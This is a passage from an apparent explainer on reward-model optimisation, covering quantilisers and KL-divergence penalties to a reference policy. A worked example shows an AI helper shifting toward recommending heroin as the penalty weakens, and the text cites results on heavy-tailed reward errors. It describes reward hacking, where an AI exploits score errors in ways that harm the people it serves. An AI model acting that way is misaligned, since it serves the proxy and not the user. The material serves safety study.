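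A quantiliser is also bad at finding anything new. If ordinary helpers would propose a cure for depression once in a million tries, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% of their proposals will propose it at most once in 10,000 tries.

### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Developers who train chatbots on a reward model commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the strength of the penalty is *λ*, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to

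*reference probability × e^(score/λ)*

so a large *λ* keeps the AI close to the reference policy and a small one lets it chase the score. Suppose the reference policy chooses ordinary help (which scores 10) 98.99% of the time, the new antidepressant (14) 1% of the time and heroin (90) 0.01% of the time.

| Penalty | Ordinary help | Antidepressant | Heroin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 20 | 98.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
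| *λ* = 10 | 76% | 1.1% | 23% |
| *λ* = 5 | 0.1% | Almost never | 99.9% |

With the strongest of these penalties, heroin stays rare, but the AI uses the antidepressant barely more than people already did. Weakening the penalty doesn't make the antidepressant the AI's main choice, because heroin scores much higher and becomes dominant first.

Unlike a quantiliser, this method puts no fixed limit on how much more likely one option can become. That matters most when the errors in the score have heavy tails, so that a few options get scores that are far too high. Kwa and colleagues prove that an AI can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

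This is because the penalty grows slowly as options get rarer. In the earlier example, an error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³. Suppose the AI behaves normally 99% of the time and 1% of the time picks from the one-in-a-million options with the largest errors. Those errors are at least 100, which adds at least 1 to its average score, and the divergence is about 0.08. If it picks from the top one in a trillion instead, the errors are at least 10,000 and add at least 100 to the average, but the divergence rises only to about 0.22. As with unpenalised optimisation, all this extra score may do people no good, or even harm them.

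Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the reward models they tested, so this result may not describe current chatbots. Gao and colleagues found in experiments that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier. It didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the original model.
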